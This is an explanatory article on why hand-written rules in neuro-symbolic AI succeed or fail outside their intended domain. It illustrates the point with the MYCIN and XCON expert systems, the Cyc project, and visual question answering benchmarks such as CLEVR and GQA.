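# Generalisation of hand-written symbolic rules in neuro-symbolic AI systems

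## What a hand-written rule is, and the ways it can fail

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit rules or programs, which a computer carries out exactly as written. Such work goes back at least to the 1990s, and interest has grown sharply since 2020, as engineers began to connect language models to theorem provers, databases and other symbolic tools. In many of these systems, a person writes the rules by hand for one domain, such as road traffic or plant identification. Some rules still work in situations their author did not have in mind, while others fail. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of work published between 2017 and 2024, list the difficulty of fitting complex domains into pre-defined rules among the practical obstacles to the approach.

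### From input to symbols to answer

The basic design is a composition of two functions:

$$y = f(g(x))$$

Here $x$ is raw input, such as a photograph. The neural network $g$ turns it into symbols, which are discrete labels such as "pedestrian" or "7", and the program $f$ computes the answer $y$ from those symbols. If a person wrote $f$ for the domain, it is a hand-written rule, whether it is one logical formula or a thousand lines of code. Rules that an algorithm extracted from data or a language model wrote don't count. Since $f$ receives only the symbols, it can't use anything in the input that $g$ has no symbol for.

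*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example in which a car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. Given a picture from the dashboard camera, a neural network might assign a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. A simple system rounds each number to yes or no and then applies the rule. Other systems apply the rule to the probabilities themselves. Driving on is right only if both are absent, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if the two are independent, so "stop" gets 0.92.

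A rule's answer depends on symbol grounding, the link between a symbol such as "pedestrian" and the pixels that show one. The programmer names the symbol, but training determines what the network links it to. A network that learns only from final answers can learn the wrong link and still get those answers right, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

### Why people write rules by hand

People often write a rule by hand because they already know it, whereas a network would need many examples to infer it and might still infer the wrong one. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, tested this with a rule called XOR, under which the answer for a row of handwritten zeros and ones is 1 if the number of ones is odd. They trained a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text) on 10,000 pictures of three digits, each labelled with the correct answer, then tested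 it on rows of five and seven. For comparison, they used the same model only to name the digits and computed the answer with a fixed circuit of logic gates. In a third version, they also trained the model to name digits, again on rows of three.

| Correct answers | 3 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on whole task | 99.8% | 46.6% | 52.0% |
| Network names digits, fixed rule answers | 97.4% | 72.8% | 60.3% |
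| Same, after training on naming digits | 99.8% | 90.5% | 83.8% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the network that learned the whole task had learned nothing about XOR that carried over to longer rows. The circuit needed no examples, but it needed correct digits, and the middle row of the table shows how much accuracy it loses when digits are wrong.

Hand-written rules are also readable. When a system gives a wrong answer, its developer can look at the symbols that went into the program. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answered "rubber" when asked what a metal cylinder was made of. The symbols showed at once that the network had labelled the cylinder as rubber and that the program had worked correctly.

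A program can also enforce a constraint by rejecting every output that breaks it, whereas a network that has learned the constraint will occasionally break it. *Position* (2026), which argues for handing constraint problems to symbolic solvers, reports that purely neural solvers are nearly perfect on problems like those in their training data but violate constraints on harder ones. More computing time reduces the violations but doesn't eliminate them. NeurASP, which uses a network only to recognise digits and leaves the rest to a logic solver, has a violation rate of zero. Its answers can still be wrong, because if the network misreads a digit, the solver returns a valid solution to the wrong problem. As Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, the guarantee holds only under assumptions about perception and the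 environment.

### Distribution shift

Those assumptions may fail when a system is used in conditions it wasn't built for. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was built or trained on and those it encounters in use, written as $p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{test}}$ in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the relation $p(y \mid x)$ between input and correct answer stays the same. The longer rows of digits are an example, as are pictures with a new brightness or contrast. Under label shift, the proportions of the answers change. For example, a clinic that opens a cancer ward sees more tumours, though each kind of tumour looks the same as before. Under concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes, as when a new law makes a formerly legal turn illegal.

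This vocabulary comes from machine learning and describes the system as a single function from $x$ to $y$. When a system has two parts, it helps to ask where the failure occurs.

### Grounding errors, coverage gaps and unstated conditions

A warehouse robot might have one hand-written rule. It lifts an object if the object is a box, the labelled weight is under 20 kilograms, the box is upright, nothing is on top of it, and the gripper has a free path to it. A neural network produces the symbols for these five conditions from camera images.

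In a **grounding error**, the rule is sound but receives a wrong symbol. The label gives 28 kilograms, the network outputs 18, and the arm tries to lift a load it cannot hold. Small changes in the input can produce many such errors. Stein and colleagues added 3% random noise to test images, too little to hinder a human viewer, and left the programs unchanged. With networks trained specially for the task, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points on handwritten formulas and by 11 on leaf identification. With a large general-purpose model in place of $g$, it fell by 6 points on each.

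A **coverage gap** occurs when no rule applies, or when the rule language cannot express the situation. The robot's rule covers only boxes, so it does not apply to a sack. If the network's only labels are "box" and "sack", it has no correct label for a steel drum. Stein and colleagues found such a gap in a program that works out how two people in a story are related. The model extracted the right family facts from the text, but the program could not derive the answer from them.

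An **unstated condition** is something the rule depends on but does not test. When the condition is false, the rule still fires, meaning that its tests come out true and it returns its verdict. Suppose the cardboard is damp. All five symbols are correct, the robot lifts the box, and the bottom gives way. A camera might well have shown the damp patch, so in the terms of the previous section $p(y \mid x)$ has not changed. The relation between the *symbols* and the correct answer has changed, because damp boxes used to be rare and none of the five symbols records dampness.

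Each kind of failure needs a different repair. A better network fixes grounding errors but doesn't help with the damp box, which needs another test added to the existing rule. The sack needs a new rule. Some failures are also easier to notice than others. When no rule fires, the robot can stop and call a worker. With the damp box, the program's record looks exactly like that of a successful lift.

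*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) treats symbolic functions as always accurate and neural ones as approximations. This is correct about the computation, since $f$ returns what its definition prescribes, but the definition may not fit the warehouse.

### The qualification problem

Unstated conditions can be added to a rule, but the work has no natural end. John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, explained why in *Circumscription* (1980) and called the obstacle the qualification problem. His example is a rule for crossing a river by rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and able to fit each other. One can keep adding qualifications until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. McCarthy also imagined giving the old puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river to a stubborn listener.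 The listener proposes walking to a bridge, since nobody said there was none. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it.

McCarthy himself proposed a catch-all condition, such as that a boat can cross the river *unless something prevents it*. The program then assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from its facts. In his toy world of blocks, moving one block onto another succeeds unless something prevents it, and the program's facts give three possible obstacles: one of the objects is not a block, one of them has something on top of it, or the block to be moved is too heavy. If none of these holds, the program concludes that the move will work. Such reasoning is non-monotonic, which means that, unlike in ordinary deduction, an additional fact can overturn a conclusion.

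The device keeps the rule short and lets a programmer add a fourth obstacle later without rewriting the rule. But it does not find that obstacle, so if someone has glued the block to the table, the program still predicts success. McCarthy acknowledged this, describing the conclusion as a conjecture that the available facts include all the relevant ones.

He also rejected the idea that probabilities would solve the problem. People must think of sea monsters before they can give them a low probability, and they ordinarily settle on the normal reading of a situation before thinking of any such possibility. A warehouse manager can partly answer this objection by counting how often the robot's rule fired on correct symbols and the lift still went wrong. This gives an estimate of the total effect of all unstated conditions without naming any of them. But an estimate from one warehouse gives no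 reason to expect the same figure in another.

### The robot moves to a second warehouse

Some invented figures show how the failures combine. Let $a$ be the network's accuracy on each symbol, $c$ the share of cases that the rule covers, and $u$ the share of covered cases in which the unstated conditions hold. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = a^5 \cdot c \cdot u$$

The company now moves the robot to a warehouse with dimmer light, more sacks and a cold store that makes cardboard damp, but doesn't change the rule.

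| | First warehouse | Second warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per symbol, $a$ | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| All five symbols right, $a^5$ | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Cases covered, $c$ | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Unstated conditions hold, $u$ | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Overall success | 84% | 35% |

No single change accounts for the fall. Success would have been 55% if only the network's accuracy had dropped, 62% if only coverage had dropped, and 73% if only $u$ had dropped.

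The figures for the network are plausible. In the XOR experiment, the untrained digit reader got every digit right in 97.1% of the three-digit images and 48.8% of the seven-digit ones. If errors on different digits are independent, accuracy per digit fell from about 99% to about 90%.

The calculation mainly assumes that errors in the five symbols are independent, which is probably too pessimistic because poor light tends to spoil several symbols in the same image. If all five were always right or wrong together, the second warehouse would have $a^5$ replaced by 0.90, and overall success would be 54%. The formula also assumes that the network's errors are unrelated to coverage and to the unstated conditions, and it counts every uncovered case as a failure, even one in which the robot safely stops and waits for help. Finally, it requires all five symbols to be right, although a wrong symbol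 does not always produce a wrong answer. Two misread digits cancel out in XOR, which is why Chen and colleagues got 60.3% of the answers right on seven-digit rows with only 48.8% of the rows fully correct. They flipped correct symbols at random and confirmed that the share of cases with every symbol right is a lower bound on the success of a correct rule.

McCarthy's remark about overloaded rules has a second meaning in light of the same arithmetic. Suppose the programmer hears about the damp boxes and adds a sixth test, "the cardboard is dry", which raises $u$ in the second warehouse from 0.85 to 0.95. The network must now get six symbols right instead of five, and $0.90^6$ is 0.53, so overall success rises only from 35.1% to 35.3%. A condition is worth stating only if the network can recognise it reliably. Even a trained network can struggle to get every item in a long list right. On a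 set of driving images with 21 labels each, Chen and colleagues' trained network got all the labels right in 37% of the test images.

### Rules that hold everywhere and rules that hold in a domain

For some rules, $c$ and $u$ are both 1 everywhere the system is used. Addition is the standard example, since 640 plus 280 is 920 in every warehouse. Chen and colleagues also tested a fixed adding circuit on pictures of two seven-digit numbers. The network read both numbers correctly in 52.06% of the pictures, and the sum was correct in 52.06%. Grounding caused practically all the failures, and a better network would have fixed them without any change to the rule.

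The lifting rule and the driving rule have no such standing. An ambulance on an emergency call may pass a red light if no pedestrian is in the road, an exception that Marconato and colleagues use themselves. "Stop for a red light" is a good rule for ordinary cars, but its wording does not limit it to them.

A single line of code can depend on both a rule of arithmetic and a rule about liquids. A programmer who writes `total = a + b` to calculate the volume in a mixing tank is also assuming, without stating it, that the volumes of liquids add. That assumption is false for water and alcohol, because a litre of each makes less than two litres of mixture. The arithmetic is still correct, but the calculated volume is too high.

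## Expert systems: MYCIN and XCON

Programmers ran into these problems in the 1970s and 1980s when they built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement with hand-written rules. These programs contained no neural networks. A human user looked at the patient or the purchase order and typed in the symbols, so the user took the place of $g$ in $y = f(g(x))$. Two of the best-known examples are MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built to advise doctors on bacterial infections, and XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used from 1980 to work out how to assemble the computers its customers ordered.

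### Production rules and the inference engine

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of production rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, draw this conclusion". *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (Van Melle, 1978) prints a typical one, RULE036, which requires a bacterium from the patient's sample to be gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen). If all three conditions hold, the rule concludes that the bacterium is *Bacteroides*, with a certainty factor of 0.6.

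A certainty factor is a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) and expresses strength of belief. It resembles a probability but doesn't obey the laws of probability. When the conditions are themselves uncertain, MYCIN takes the lowest of their certainty factors and multiplies it by the rule's own:

$$CF_{\text{conclusion}} = CF_{\text{rule}} \times \min(CF_1, CF_2, CF_3)$$

Suppose the stain and the shape are certain but the doctor gives only 0.7 to "anaerobic". The conclusion then gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If a second rule supports *Bacteroides* with 0.5, it closes half the remaining distance to 1, raising the total to 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.71.

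The inference engine, the part of the program that selects which rules to try, contains no medical knowledge. MYCIN's engine works backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It retrieves every rule that could meet that goal, including RULE036, and checks the conditions. If it doesn't yet have a value for "anaerobic", finding one becomes a new goal, and the engine searches for rules that could supply it. If no rule can, it prompts the doctor for the value. If the doctor doesn't know, the engine skips RULE036 and continues with the other rules.

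Because the engine is separate from the rules, a programmer can add a rule without changing the rest of the program. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, counted 200 rules in MYCIN, and by 1978 there were almost 500.

### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a blinded test that compared the program with doctors on the treatment of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford, from a medical student to five faculty specialists, each used the same written summaries to choose drugs. The patients' actual treatments formed a tenth set for comparison.

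Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that a computer was involved. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases a majority accepted (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable germ |
|---|---|---|---|
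| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0 or 1 each |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it received 52 favourable ratings to the best faculty member's 50, a difference far too small to rank them. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that ten cases is a small sample. It is safer to conclude that MYCIN, with about 500 rules, performed roughly as well as Stanford's specialists and much better than a student. Its unfavourable ratings, 35% of the total, partly reflect disagreement among the judges. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the eight judges. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable.

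All ten patients had meningitis, and people had already summarised each case. The study therefore tested the rules in the domain for which they were written, using correct symbolic inputs.

### The cholera patient

John McCarthy tried MYCIN on a case outside that domain, which he describes in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). When a user reports the cholera bacterium in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up, because cholera kills through loss of fluid and MYCIN recommends no treatment for the diarrhoea.

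MYCIN's rules depend on the unstated assumption that the patient will live long enough for the antibiotic to work. The program had symbols for bacteria, symptoms, laboratory tests, sites of infection and drugs, but McCarthy points out that it had none for illness or death. A programmer would therefore have had to extend the vocabulary before adding a test for this condition to a rule.

McCarthy contrasts this with Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. If a user typed in the name of the bacterium, the program returned "unrecognized response". This coverage gap is fairly harmless because the doctor can see that the program has no answer, whereas the cholera advice looks like any other advice. He called such programs brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually fail to detect their own limits.

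He didn't claim that MYCIN would have killed anyone. A physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. He thought the program did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some. But this defence depends on the user being a doctor, and it weakens the more a system acts without one.

Rules can also go out of date within their own domain. Shortliffe prints a rule that classes five antibiotics, including vancomycin, as unsuitable for patients with meningitis, with a certainty factor of 1. American guidelines now recommend vancomycin, together with another antibiotic, as the first treatment for adults with suspected bacterial meningitis, because strains that resist the older drugs have spread. The rule does not mention resistance or give any other reason for rejecting vancomycin, so a later programmer could not tell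 from the rule that it needed review.

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a study of MYCIN's rules, traces this to how they were condensed. Each rule links an observation directly to a conclusion and leaves out the model of the disease that justifies the link, which makes the rules harder to understand and modify. Writing down the model as well would have taken a lot of work. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, judged that programs reasoning from underlying principles were usually too slow for real applications on the computers of the day, so practical systems relied on what experts could put into words.

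### XCON in the factory

MYCIN never went into routine use. XCON did, and its history shows what it takes to keep hand-written rules working while their domain changes.

DEC let customers assemble a computer from hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Orders often lacked a necessary part or combined parts that did not work together. Specialists called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the factory. Several attempts to automate the job with conventional programs had failed. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, started on a rule-based program in December 1978 and called it R1. DEC later renamed it XCON.

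XCON's inference engine works forwards from a description of the partly configured machine. On each cycle, it finds the rules whose conditions match the description and applies one, which changes the description and makes other rules applicable. If two rules match and one is a special case of the other, the engine applies the special case. The conditions are very specific. One rule for fitting a circuit board has eight, including that there are enough free slots of the right type and that the electrical load on them is known. Configuring a typical order took about 1,000 steps.

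The number of rules grew as follows. The figures up to 1980 come from McDermott's account, *The Formative Years* (1981). The 1983 figure comes from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a history that draws on a retrospective by McDermott and Judith Bachant of DEC. The last figure comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules | Stage |
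|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration on simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for formal testing |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a rewrite that removed redundant rules |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all DEC's US assembly plants |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | Covers all DEC systems sold in significant volume |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

Changing half of XCON's 6,200 rules each year meant changing about 60 a week. Wright (1993) cites a similar DEC estimate, that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year, and calls the effort of keeping the rules current and consistent the most serious drawback of the approach. In 1987, Soloway and colleagues found that XCON performed satisfactorily but was increasingly hard to change. By then DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language, RIME, chiefly to make maintenance easier.

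### How accurate it was

In the autumn of 1979, six experts checked R1's output on 50 recent orders, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, nearly all in details that human configurers did not work out. DEC began using the program and expected that it would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly.

From May to December 1980, however, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders. McDermott sorted the causes into five classes of roughly equal size: incorrect rules, missing rules, incorrect component descriptions, mistakes in entering the order, and false alarms. On these figures, incorrect or missing rules affected about 16% of orders, and good rules applied to bad data affected another 16%. He attributed the disappointing results to the small size of the test. Fifty orders were a tiny fraction of those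 possible, and the program was still, in his words, "a very inexperienced configurer".

XCON improved a great deal. According to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with an accuracy of 95 to 98%. That would still leave between 1,600 and 4,000 faulty configurations. More importantly, the program was constantly being repaired, so the figure doesn't show how well the rules of 1980 would have handled the orders of 1986.

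### Why the rules kept changing

According to McDermott's figures, XCON grew from 500 to 850 rules in the second half of 1980. Only about 100 of the 350 new rules filled gaps that problem reports had revealed in what the experts had told the programmers. The other 250 were added because people wanted the program to do something new.

About 50 of them dealt with incomplete orders. R1 added any missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But when a factory received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it had no use for a diagram full of parts that nobody had ordered. The rule for adding parts was correct as engineering, but it relied on an unstated assumption about how the factory worked, which was false for about 20% of orders.

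Another 100 rules let R1 follow special guidelines for customers who bought many nearly identical machines, since the existing rules assumed typical use. A further 100 arranged the cabinets on the floor. Until then, R1 had assumed that every room was long enough to fit the cabinets in a straight line, so it could not work out the exact length of some cables. This did little harm in the factory, but it began to matter when DEC planned to give R1 to its sales offices, where staff knew what the customer's room looked like.

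New products also required changes. In October 1980, DEC's staff extended the rules to a second computer, the VAX-11/750. Much of the knowledge carried over, but some constraints differed, and someone had to identify them.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Each of these changes required an expert to explain something in English and a programmer to turn it into a rule. Researchers came to call this slow and expensive step the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

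Part of the difficulty was translating expert knowledge into rules. Van Melle notes that the simple rule format sometimes did not suit the complexity of medical decisions, and that MYCIN's backward reasoning confused experts who were new to it. A research tool let doctors enter rules directly when they saw the program make a mistake, and could then check that the new rule at least applied to the current case. Some experts found that writing rules made their decisions more consistent.

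The harder problem was that experts could not list what they knew. McDermott found that they noticed missing knowledge only when they saw the program make a mistake, which often reminded them of several related exceptions. In April 1979 he guessed that R1 had about half the rules it needed. By September it had three times as many as in April, and the special situations had needed twice as many rules as the basic task. For two subtasks the experts swore that they had told him everything, so he wrote ordinary fixed procedures instead of rules. They were mistaken, and his team later replaced the procedures with about 25 rules.

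Asking an expert whether a rule base is complete has limited value, because the expert may sincerely say yes and think of the exceptions only when a case brings them up. Learning rules from data avoids the interview, but those rules can also reflect only the cases in the data.

### Cyc

McCarthy had argued since 1958 that the remedy for brittleness was to give programs common sense. In 1984 Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, began the Cyc project to do this by hand at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. He led the project until his death in 2023. His staff wrote down, in a formal language, facts too obvious to appear in textbooks, such as that dead people stay dead and that nobody can be in two places at once. An expert system that had no specialised rule for a case could then use general ones. With a few facts about dying, it might reject a two-week cure for a patient who has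 two days to live.

Lenat also hoped to get past the bottleneck. He expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, the program would understand ordinary text well enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

Cyc grew to tens of millions of statements and took well over a thousand person-years of work. Its developers soon found that common-sense statements also depend on unstated conditions. For example, "Vampires do not exist" is true in a hospital but false in a discussion of *Dracula*. So they divided the knowledge into contexts, called microtheories, each with its own assumptions. This keeps contradictory statements apart, but someone still has to decide which context a new situation belongs to.

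Cycorp, the company that took over the project, sold the technology to businesses and government agencies. Reading never replaced hand-entry in Cyc on the scale Lenat had hoped for. It is harder to say how much Cyc reduced brittleness. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who study common-sense reasoning, noted in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do. Cyc has had no equivalent of MYCIN's blinded test, though the lack of one doesn't prove that it failed.

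### The case for a narrow rule base

DEC took the opposite course from Lenat, keeping the domain narrow and paying people to maintain the rules. In *R1 And Beyond* (1984), DEC engineer Stephen Polit wrote that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and that a system without updates would quickly become obsolete. DEC's first XCON group had 12 people, and those who maintained the rules needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. The company later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

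The expense seems to have been worth it. XCON saved an estimated $25 million a year, according to the Middlesex page. Even if the group had grown tenfold, to 120 people at an assumed $100,000 each, it would have cost $12 million a year. DEC also had no cheaper program to use instead, since its conventional ones had failed.

McDermott worried that managers would expect XCON to be finished one day. Finished programs, he wrote, have no bugs by definition, but "when experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead." He wanted DEC to treat XCON like an expert, who keeps learning and sometimes makes mistakes.

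DEC could tolerate XCON's mistakes because they were easy to find and cheap to fix. DEC designed the components itself, so it could learn about new ones before customers ordered them. A technical editor checked the diagrams before technicians built anything, and a missing cable was obvious. Maintaining MYCIN would have been much harder because its maintainers did not control which bacteria became resistant, and even eight specialists with the full case summary often could not agree on whether a prescription was wrong.

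## Answering questions about images with a fixed set of functions

MYCIN and XCON relied on people to supply their symbols. In the late 2010s, researchers built systems in which neural networks supplied the symbols, and often tested them on visual question answering, which means answering a written question about a picture. People still write a library of small functions for these systems, such as one that counts objects. The functions form a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of task, and a neural network translates each question into a program that combines them. Programs built from a small library can answer a very large number of questions, as long as the functions can express them.

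### CLEVR

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test with 100,000 computer-generated pictures and about a million questions. Each picture shows three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Software generated each question by picking one of 90 program templates, filling in details such as a colour, and running the program on the scene's data to get the correct answer. A matching English template supplied the wording. Every question therefore has a program built from a known list of functions.

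Take the question "How many metal things are left of the green cube?" and a scene with four objects: (1) a green rubber cube, (2) a red metal cylinder to its left, (3) a blue rubber sphere to its left, and (4) a grey metal cube to its right.

| Function | Result |
|---|---|
| `scene` | Objects 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| `filter` (green cube) | Object 1 |
| `unique` | Object 1, after a check that there is only one |
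| `relate` (left) | Objects 2, 3 |
| `filter` (metal) | Object 2 |
| `count` | 1 |

Even these simple functions involve choices. The meaning of "left" depends on viewpoint and context, and Johnson and colleagues had trouble generating questions that matched ordinary usage, so they defined it geometrically, based on the camera's direction. Within CLEVR this definition can't be wrong, because it also determined the answers. They warned that a hand-crafted system with explicit knowledge of CLEVR might do well on the test but "will not generalize to real-world settings".

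### Two systems with near-perfect scores

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) describe a system called NS-VQA in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*. One neural network finds the objects in the picture and lists their shape, size, colour, material and position. Another translates the question into a program. Yi and colleagues wrote a set of Python functions by hand to match CLEVR's list of functions, and these run the program on the list of objects.

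The vision network was trained on 4,000 pictures with labelled objects. The translator was trained first on 270 questions with their correct programs, three for each template, and then on questions where the only feedback was whether the final answer was right. NS-VQA answered 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. When the translator started with only one program per template, accuracy was 74.4%, so even a perfect library of functions is of limited use if the translator hasn't learned to use it.

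*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system, NS-CL, with 13 hand-written functions and hand-written rules for picking out words such as "red" in a question. The system learned what red looks like from pictures, questions and answers, beginning with easy questions about small scenes, and needed no example programs or labels for colour or shape. It scored 98.9% after training on 5,000 pictures, less than a tenth of CLEVR's training set. On CLEVR, the hand-written functions mainly reduced the training data needed, since two rival networks that also had to learn operations such as counting scored 67.3% and 54.2% with a tenth of the pictures but about 99% with all of them.

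The functions also carried over to larger scenes. A hand-written `count`, for example, works the same way on ten objects as on five. After learning its visual concepts from short questions about scenes with fewer than six objects, NS-CL scored 98.8% on scenes and questions of all sizes. Its translator had already been trained on the full range of questions, so this result measures how well the functions and visual concepts generalise.

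NS-CL and NS-VQA handle failed programs differently. If a question refers to "the cylinder" and the scene contains two, NS-CL stops and reports an ambiguous reference. If one NS-VQA function passes the wrong type of data to the next, the system picks a possible answer at random. Guessing makes sense on a test that gives no credit for declining to answer, but it hides a failure that the program had detected.

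### New colours and new worlds

In the training pictures of one CLEVR variant, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test pictures, the two shapes swap colours. NS-VQA's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9% after the swap, because its vision network had learned to use colour as a clue to shape. Yi and colleagues fixed this grounding error without changing the functions, by training a separate shape recogniser on greyscale images. This raised accuracy on the swapped colours to 98.4%.

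When Mao and colleagues applied NS-CL to scenes from the video game Minecraft, some questions were about the closest animal, but the system's library had no function for finding the closest of several objects. They added one, along with a function that tests whether an object belongs to a set, and NS-CL then scored 93.3%. A person had to work out what was missing, as when DEC extended XCON to a second computer.

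### Questions written by people

CLEVR-Humans keeps CLEVR's pictures but replaces the generated questions with questions written by people. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) describes how the dataset's developers asked crowd workers for questions that would be hard for a smart robot. The answers had to already occur in CLEVR. Three other workers tried each question, and the developers discarded any question that most of the three got wrong.

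The system in that paper used CLEVR's list of functions, but each function was a small trained network. It scored 95.4% on the generated questions and 54.0% on the human-written ones, which rose to 66.6% after its translator was also trained on human-written questions. NS-VQA, which used hand-written functions, reached 67.8% at best with similar extra training.

NS-VQA reads CLEVR pictures almost perfectly, so vision errors can explain very little of its 32-point fall. The remaining causes include the translator, which can misread unfamiliar wording, and the way people use "left" and "right", which differs from CLEVR's geometry. Neither paper measures how much each cause contributes. When a speaker's meaning of "left" differs from the function's definition, a program can run correctly but answer a different question from the one asked. The function therefore depends on an unstated condition,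 that the speaker shares its definition.

The remaining cause is missing functions. For example, no CLEVR function identifies the unique shape in "What color is the object with a unique shape?" A program could loop over the shapes and pick the one with only one object, but CLEVR's language has no loops. MYCIN flagged a bacterium that it had no entry for, whereas a trained translator builds the closest program it can from the functions it has, and the user sees an ordinary answer with no warning.

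### Real photographs

Hudson and Manning (2019) used photographs instead of rendered shapes in *GQA*. They generated 22 million questions from scene graphs, which are structured lists of the objects in a picture with their attributes and relations. People answered 89.3% of the questions correctly, while strong models of the time answered 54.1% correctly.

Every GQA question comes with a program, so researchers can measure the sources of error separately. In *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020) did this with a small logical language that could express 98% of the questions. They first ran the correct programs on the correct scene graphs, then replaced the scene graphs with a network's output, and finally replaced the programs as well.

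| Symbols | Programs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 96% |
| From a network | Correct | 51.9% |
| From a network | From a network | 51.5% |

Perception errors therefore lowered accuracy by about 44 percentage points, and translation errors by less than one. The 44 is approximate because the top figure comes from a different portion of GQA. When Amizadeh and colleagues inspected the 4% error that remained with correct inputs, they found that almost all of it came from mistakes in GQA's annotations. Missing functions could have lowered accuracy by at most about two points.

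That last figure is weak evidence of how well the library would serve real users. Hudson and Manning's software could generate only questions that had a program, so a library that covers those programs will cover nearly all the questions. GQA has harder pictures and CLEVR-Humans has harder questions, but someone asking about their own photographs would give the system both at once.

Mao and colleagues also tested NS-CL on photographs with questions written by people, from the VQS dataset. The system chose among 18 possible answers and did about as well as two ordinary neural networks, so its large advantage in data efficiency on CLEVR did not lead to higher accuracy on VQS. In one example, it gave the right answer even though its program had selected a dish instead of the cake.

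Strict logic may be a disadvantage when the symbols are poor. Amizadeh and colleagues gave the same visual features to LXMERT, a network that is trained on large amounts of paired images and text and answers without an explicit program. It scored 61.1% on GQA, about ten points more than the logical system. LXMERT correctly answered 38% of the questions that the logical system got wrong even with correct programs, for example by relying on what pictures usually contain. But it also missed 18% of the questions that the logical system got right.

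### Language models write the programs

Language models later removed the need to train a translator for each domain. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presents VisProg, which gives the language model GPT-3 a few questions with hand-written programs and has it write a program for a new question. The program can call 20 functions that Gupta and Kembhavi chose. One example question is whether a small truck is to the left or right of some people wearing helmets. The program finds the people, crops the picture to the area on one side of them, and calls a question-answering network to check for a small truck there. On a sample of GQA questions, VisProg scored 2.7 points higher than that network alone.

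ViperGPT (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) has a language model write ordinary Python. Python has loops and conditions, so a program can look for a unique shape without a special function. Asked how many muffins each child can have "for it to be fair", ViperGPT wrote a program that found eight muffins and two children and divided eight by two. The programs can still get information from the picture only through functions that people listed in advance, such as `find` and `compute_depth`. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, against 44.7% for BLIP-2, the network it calls for simple visual questions.

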